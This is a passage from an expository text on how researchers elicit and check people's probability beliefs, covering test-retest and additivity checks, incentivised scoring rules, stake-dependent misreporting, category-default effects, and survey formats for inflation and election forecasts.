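Suppose a subject gives rain a 60 per cent chance at the start of a session and 70 per cent at the end, and she learned nothing new about the weather in between. If her belief stayed the same, at least one report contains an error. Write b for her belief, c for a bias that affects both reports equally, and e₁ and e₂ for random slips:

first report = b + c + e₁

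second report = b + c + e₂.

The difference between the reports is e₁ − e₂. If the slips are independent and have the same variance, the difference has twice the variance of one slip. So if the differences over many questions have a standard deviation of 7 points, the slips have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

The bias c cancels along with the belief, so a subject who misreads the scale and always adds ten points to her belief still passes this check.

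The check can also underestimate random error if the subject remembers her first answer and repeats it, or overestimate it if she thinks about the question again and changes her mind. Putting other questions in between makes the first answer harder to remember but gives her more time to reconsider.

### Adding up the parts

An additivity check tests whether the probabilities of the parts sum to the probability of the whole. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) reports an experiment that allows this check, run in a betting pool for the 2022 football World Cup. For each of four matches, some bettors gave separate probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. The others saw two of these outcomes combined, such as "Serbia wins or draw". Each bettor's version of each match was assigned at random, and 415 bettors remained in the analysis.

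| Match | Combined outcome | Average when asked as one outcome | Average sum when asked as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| France v Denmark | France wins or draw | 75% | 80% |
| Portugal v Uruguay | Uruguay wins or draw | 44% | 50% |
| Spain v Germany | Germany wins or draw | 58% | 63% |
| Serbia v Switzerland | Serbia wins or draw | 40% | 53% |

The sum was significantly higher in all four matches. If the bettors' beliefs were additive and the question did not change them, at least one version must have produced inaccurate reports.

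But people's beliefs may not be additive. A bettor who sees "draw" on its own line may think of ways the match could end level that did not occur to her when she read "Serbia wins or draw". Her belief about the combined outcome would then depend on how the question was asked, and a faithful method would record the inconsistency. Zihlmann connects his results to earlier work, including Tversky and Koehler (1994), on how descriptions of the possibilities affect probability judgements.

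Distorted reports can also pass the check that answers sum to 100. Suppose someone believes that a home win has a 50 per cent chance, a draw 30 and an away win 20, but moves every answer halfway towards 50. If a researcher asks about each outcome on a separate screen, she answers 50, 40 and 35, which sum to 125, so the check detects the problem. If the researcher asks only about "a draw" and "no draw", she answers 40 and 60, which sum to 100 because the distortion raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other.

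### Comparing reports with choices

In *Belief Elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) compared five incentivised methods with simply asking people for their beliefs. Subjects played a two-player game and reported how likely they thought each of the other player's possible actions was. Trautmann and van de Kuilen checked whether the reports were additive and how well they predicted both the other players' behaviour and the subjects' own choices.

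The five incentivised methods did not differ from one another. Together, their answers predicted subjects' own choices better than the unpaid answers did, but they were no more additive or accurate. The result for choices favours incentives, and a test of accuracy alone would not have shown it.

The evidence from comparing reported beliefs with choices depends on the model that connects them. Suppose a player in the ultimatum game divides 10 euros and can offer either 5, which the other player will certainly accept, or 2. If she cares only about her expected earnings, she should offer 2 when she thinks the chance of acceptance is above 62.5 per cent, because 8 times that chance then exceeds 5. If she reports a chance of 75 per cent and offers 5, she looks inconsistent. But if getting away with an unfair offer would bother her as much as losing 2 euros, she should offer 2 only when the chance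 is above 83 per cent, so her report fits her choice. The check is also too coarse to detect many errors. For example, a player who believes the chance is 70 per cent but reports 95 and offers 2 would pass.

A distorted report may even predict choices better than a faithful one. In the earlier example of the quadratic rule, a risk-averse subject who believed 70 per cent did best to report about 62. Her risk aversion may also lead her to make the safe offer of 5. A researcher using the cutoff of 62.5 per cent would then predict that offer correctly from the distorted report but wrongly from the faithful one.

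This probably doesn't fully explain Trautmann and van de Kuilen's result, because their incentivised methods performed about equally well despite differing in how far they allowed for attitudes to risk. The incentives may also have made people think harder about the other player, so that they reported the belief they were acting on. The check cannot show whether this extra thought made the reports more faithful or changed the beliefs themselves.

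### When the subject cares what happens

A subject who understands a bet and wants to win it may still not reveal her belief. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) considers people whose preferences depend on the outcome they are predicting. For example, a football fan may value a cash prize more if her team wins, because she would enjoy spending it on a celebration.

Let b be her belief that the team will win, and let k be the value of the prize to her after a win divided by its value otherwise. Under the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of a prize, she chooses the report r that maximises

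b · k · [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − b) · (1 − r²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r / (1 − r) = k · b / (1 − b).

She reports her belief only if k = 1. The table shows three fans who all submit the same report.

| Belief that the team will win | Value of the prize after a win, relative to otherwise | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 67% | 1 | 67% |
| 80% | ½ | 67% |

The third fan values the prize more if her team does not win, perhaps as a consolation. Collecting more bets for this prize would not distinguish the three fans, because every bet depends on the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of the prize in that outcome. The first fan puts the odds of a win at 1 to 1 and the second puts them at 2 to 1, but a win doubles the value of the prize for the first fan, so both make the same choices. Tsakas notes that theorists have known about this problem for decades,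 but experimenters usually assume k = 1.

The fan's report goes wrong only if the outcome changes how much the prize is worth to her. Even if a win would make her happy, k is still 1 as long as 100 euros are worth the same to her whether the team wins or loses.

Tsakas proposes one more question that reveals the direction of misreporting. The experimenter needs an action that makes the event more likely, such as donating money to a candidate's campaign. After reporting the probability that the candidate will win, the subject chooses between two coin tosses.

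| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option | Prize and donation | Neither |
| Hedging option | Prize only | Donation only |

Both options give a 50 per cent chance of the prize and a 50 per cent chance of the donation, but the risky option gives her the prize only if the donation is made, and the hedging option only if it is not. Suppose she believes the candidate has a 50 per cent chance of winning, or 60 per cent with the donation, and values the prize at 2 if the candidate wins and 1 otherwise. The prize is worth 1.5 to her without the donation and 1.6 with it, so she picks the risky option. Tsakas proves that a subject who prefers the risky option has reported too high a probability, and one who prefers the hedging option too low a probability. If she is indifferent, her report equals her belief.

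This test is attractive because the experimenter doesn't need to know how much the donation changes the subject's belief. But it reveals only the direction of the error, and the options may differ very little in value. A small donation might raise the candidate's chances by a tenth of a percentage point, making the prize worth 1.501 instead of 1.5. A subject could easily ignore that difference and pick the hedging option because it guarantees a good outcome. Tsakas also requires that the action not matter to her directly, but a committed Democrat may well be pleased about a donation to the Democrats for its own sake. His proof shows what an ideal subject would choose, so experiments would still have to show that real subjects respond to such small differences.

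### Equivalent questions with different answers

Zihlmann's bettors may have had stakes in the matches, but he found similar shifts where this is less plausible. His explanation is that people mix their belief with a default that gives every category on the screen the same probability. If b is the belief, d the default and α the weight on the default, then

report = (1 − α) · b + α · d.

The default for each category is 50 per cent when there are two categories and 25 per cent when there are four. A researcher can therefore change the default without changing the event or the payment.

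Zihlmann asked 104 subjects in a laboratory experiment how likely it was that a computer had selected Urn A. In one version, the alternative was Urn B. In the other, he divided Urn B into two identical urns, B and C, and left the chance of Urn A unchanged. In a second experiment, he asked 101 subjects how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. Half gave probabilities for ranking first and not ranking first, while the others gave a probability for each of the four ranks. Only the probability of ranking first counted for payment.

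The inflation data come from a survey by the German central bank in June 2022. A random half of the sample was given ten categories, two of which covered inflation between −2 and 2 per cent. The other half was given fourteen categories, six of which covered that range.

| Event | Lower and higher default | Average reports | Estimated weight on the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer selected Urn A | 33% and 50% | 45.6% and 50.0% | 0.26 |
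| Ranking first of four | 25% and 50% | 21.6% and 37.7% | 0.64 |
| Combined outcome in a football match | 50% and 67% | 54.1% and 61.6% | 0.45 |
| Inflation between −2 and 2% | 20% and 43% | 5.7% and 8.7% | 0.13 |

In all four cases, people reported a higher probability when the default was higher. Zihlmann paid his laboratory subjects by the binarized rule and, following Danz and colleagues, told them only that accuracy would pay best. The bettors also had an incentive to be accurate and did not see the formula unless they asked for it. The inflation survey offered no reward for accuracy, but the other three results show that good incentives do not prevent these shifts.

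In the ranking experiment, one person in four ranks first, so the average chance of ranking first must be 25 per cent. A researcher who used two categories would get an average report of 37.7 per cent and conclude that subjects were overconfident, while one who used four would get 21.6 per cent and find no significant overconfidence. Random assignment should have given both groups the same beliefs on average, so the two figures cannot both be the average belief, and the experiment gives no reason to assume that either is.

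A researcher should treat a single report as an answer to a particular question, not as the belief itself. Comparisons between groups are safer if everyone answers in the same format. If everyone's report puts a weight of 0.45 on the same default and 0.55 on their own belief, a true ten-point difference in beliefs appears as a difference of 5.5 points, which is too small but has the right sign. If two surveys use different response categories, a change in reported inflation expectations between them might come entirely from the categories.

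### Can the default be removed?

Zihlmann uses the shift between the two versions to estimate the original belief. He divides the gap between the average reports by the gap between the defaults to get α, and then calculates

inferred belief = (report − α · d) / (1 − α).

For the ranking question, this gives an average of about 15.5 per cent, so subjects now look underconfident. But the estimated weight of 0.64 is imprecise. The published effect size implies a standard error of about 0.18, so the true weight could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.

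Zihlmann chose α to account for the gap between the average reports, so subtracting α · d removes that gap whatever caused it. The calculation therefore guarantees a result he counts in favour of the inferred beliefs, that they no longer depend on which version people answered. A tougher test is whether the same weight works for different events. Calculated from the rounded averages for the football matches, the weight is between 0.3 and 0.4 for three of them and almost 0.8 for Serbia against Switzerland. A single weight of 0.45 is too high for the first three and too low for the Switzerland match, which many bettors probably cared about in particular because the pool was Swiss.

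He also compares the inferred beliefs with the match results. Their average absolute error was 0.052 lower than that of the original reports, but their average squared error was almost the same (p = 0.917). The lower absolute error is weak evidence for the correction, because exaggerating a belief can reduce absolute error. If an event has a 60 per cent chance, a report of 60 has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while a report of 100 has one of 0.40. The correction moves reports away from the default, often towards the ends of the scale, so it can reduce absolute error without bringing any report closer to what the person believes.

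The inferred beliefs agreed better with the scores that bettors had predicted in the regular tournament, under both absolute and squared error. But a predicted score only shows whether the bettor expected the event. If she thinks it has a 70 per cent chance and bets on it, reporting 70 per cent faithfully gives a squared error of 0.09 against that bet, while exaggerating to 90 per cent gives an error of only 0.01.

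The urn experiment offers a better test because the right answers are known and Zihlmann did not use them to estimate α. About 80 per cent of the inferred beliefs were at least as close to the right answer as the original reports. However, the average errors of the inferred beliefs and the reports differed significantly only after he excluded reports that looked like simple mistakes. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the categories change reports than that this correction recovers the belief.

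### Setting a curve for inflation

Surveys can avoid fixed categories by letting respondents choose the range themselves. In *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2024) first asked a representative US sample for the lowest and highest inflation they expected. Respondents then used two sliders to set the mean and variance of a beta distribution, a smooth curve that covers a limited range and has a shape determined by two parameters.

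Suppose a respondent expects inflation between 0 and 10 per cent and sets a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean is m = 0.4 and the variance is v = 0.04. The two parameters are

m · [m(1 − m)/v − 1] = 2 and (1 − m) · [m(1 − m)/v − 1] = 3.

The curve is then proportional to x(10 − x)², where x is the inflation rate, and it peaks at 3.3 per cent. The respondent has specified a whole distribution with four numbers. But a beta distribution cannot have two peaks inside its range, so she could not use one to say that inflation will probably be close to either 2 or 8 per cent.

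The economists compared this method with the bins that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses in its consumer survey. Their method produced higher average expectations and much narrower distributions. Both differences could arise if respondents tend to give the Fed's bins more equal probabilities, because those bins extend equally far above and below zero, so this tendency would lower the average and widen the distribution. But their method's distributions could also be narrow because respondents give too small a range in the first step and cannot put any probability outside it.

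Gonzalez-Fernandez and colleagues relied on what respondents told them to judge whether their new method reflected beliefs better. In the working paper, they say respondents found the method easier and more engaging and felt it let them express their beliefs better. In the published version, *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* (2025), they conclude that the method's distributions reflected beliefs more accurately "across several dimensions" and correlated more strongly with respondents' point predictions (single-number forecasts of inflation).

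These are reasonable checks, but neither comes close to observing the belief. People can enjoy using a tool that misrepresents their beliefs. A correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift, such as the method adding two percentage points to everyone's mean. And setting the mean with a slider is very similar to making a point prediction, so someone who has already predicted 4 per cent may move the slider to 4 to be consistent, whether or not 4 was a careful answer.

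### Five formats for a survey

Leemann and colleagues compared five survey formats, first against known distributions and then on a real election. In the experiments, about 3,600 people saw 100 hypothetical election results drawn from one of four distributions. Each person then answered in one format.

In the Manski format, subjects give the most likely value, a lower and an upper bound, and the probabilities that go with the bounds. In the quantile format, they give the median and the two quartiles, and can correct their answers. Bins and Balls works like Distribution Builder. In two interval formats, subjects give the most likely value and the chance of a result outside a fixed range, either 40 to 60 per cent or 45 to 55 per cent.

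The political scientists fitted one beta distribution to each group's answers and measured its distance from the target using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Before the 2020 election, they also asked 500 other people about the share of the popular vote Donald Trump would win.

| Format | Total divergence from the four known distributions | Standard deviation of beliefs about Trump's vote share |
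|---|---|---|
| Manski | 0.28 | 5.4 points |
| Quantile | 0.65 | 7.5 points |
| Bins and Balls | 0.91 | 13.1 points |
| Interval, 40 to 60 | 1.31 | 17.9 points |
| Interval, 45 to 55 | 1.48 | 16.3 points |

The Manski format matched the known distributions best overall, although the quantile format was closer for both symmetric ones. Bins and Balls pulled answers towards the middle of the scale. For one lopsided distribution with a mean of 67 per cent, its fitted mean was 60 per cent.

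This seems to conflict with Goldstein and Rothschild's finding that people did better with a histogram than with direct questions, but the two studies used different questions and measures. Leemann and colleagues judged the average belief of a group, in which individual errors can cancel out. When Goldstein and Rothschild left out people with inconsistent answers, their two methods also produced equally accurate group averages.

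For the Trump question, the researchers had no known distribution, so they looked for plausible results with low variance. On its own, this is a poor test of faithfulness, because someone who doesn't follow politics may be very unsure about the result, and a format that understated her uncertainty would look better. The experiments make the judgement more convincing, because the interval formats also produced distributions that were too wide when the researchers knew the right answer. The wide distributions these formats produced for Trump's vote share are probably partly reporting error. Even the Manski format overstated the spread of one known distribution, giving a standard deviation of about 10 points when the true value was 6.4.

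With the Manski format, Republicans expected Trump to get 52.3 per cent of the vote and Democrats expected 44.1. Tsakas mentions gaps like this as an example of cases where reports cannot show whether the two groups really disagreed or some of their members exaggerated to support their side. The researchers' experiments with hypothetical elections cannot show this either, because nobody had a favourite in those elections.

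### What agreement between checks adds

Suppose a respondent predicts that Trump will get 52 per cent, draws a distribution with a mean of 52, and gives the same answers a week later. She is unlikely to have clicked at random or misunderstood one of the tools. But if she raised her prediction out of loyalty to her party, she probably raised the mean of her distribution too, and she may do both again a week later, so that her answers agree but are all too high.

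A shared bias can make a method look better. Suppose beliefs have a variance of 100 across people, and a method and its check each add independent random errors with a variance of 50. The correlation between the two answers is 100/150, or 0.67. Suppose each person also has a bias that shifts both answers equally, and that this bias is unrelated to beliefs and has a variance of 50 across people. The correlation rises to 150/200, or 0.75, although both answers are now further from the beliefs on average.

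Zihlmann raises the possibility that the way options are divided up also influences what people choose. A report and a choice could then agree because both lean towards the same default.

Agreement between answers is more informative when the likely biases would push them apart. In Zihlmann's ranking experiment, asking people twice about "first" and "not first" would probably have given an average of around 38 per cent for "first" both times, which would have seemed to confirm that they were overconfident. Asking about all four ranks instead gave 21.6 per cent. If that version had also given 38 per cent, it would have been good evidence that the number of categories was not responsible for the two-category result.
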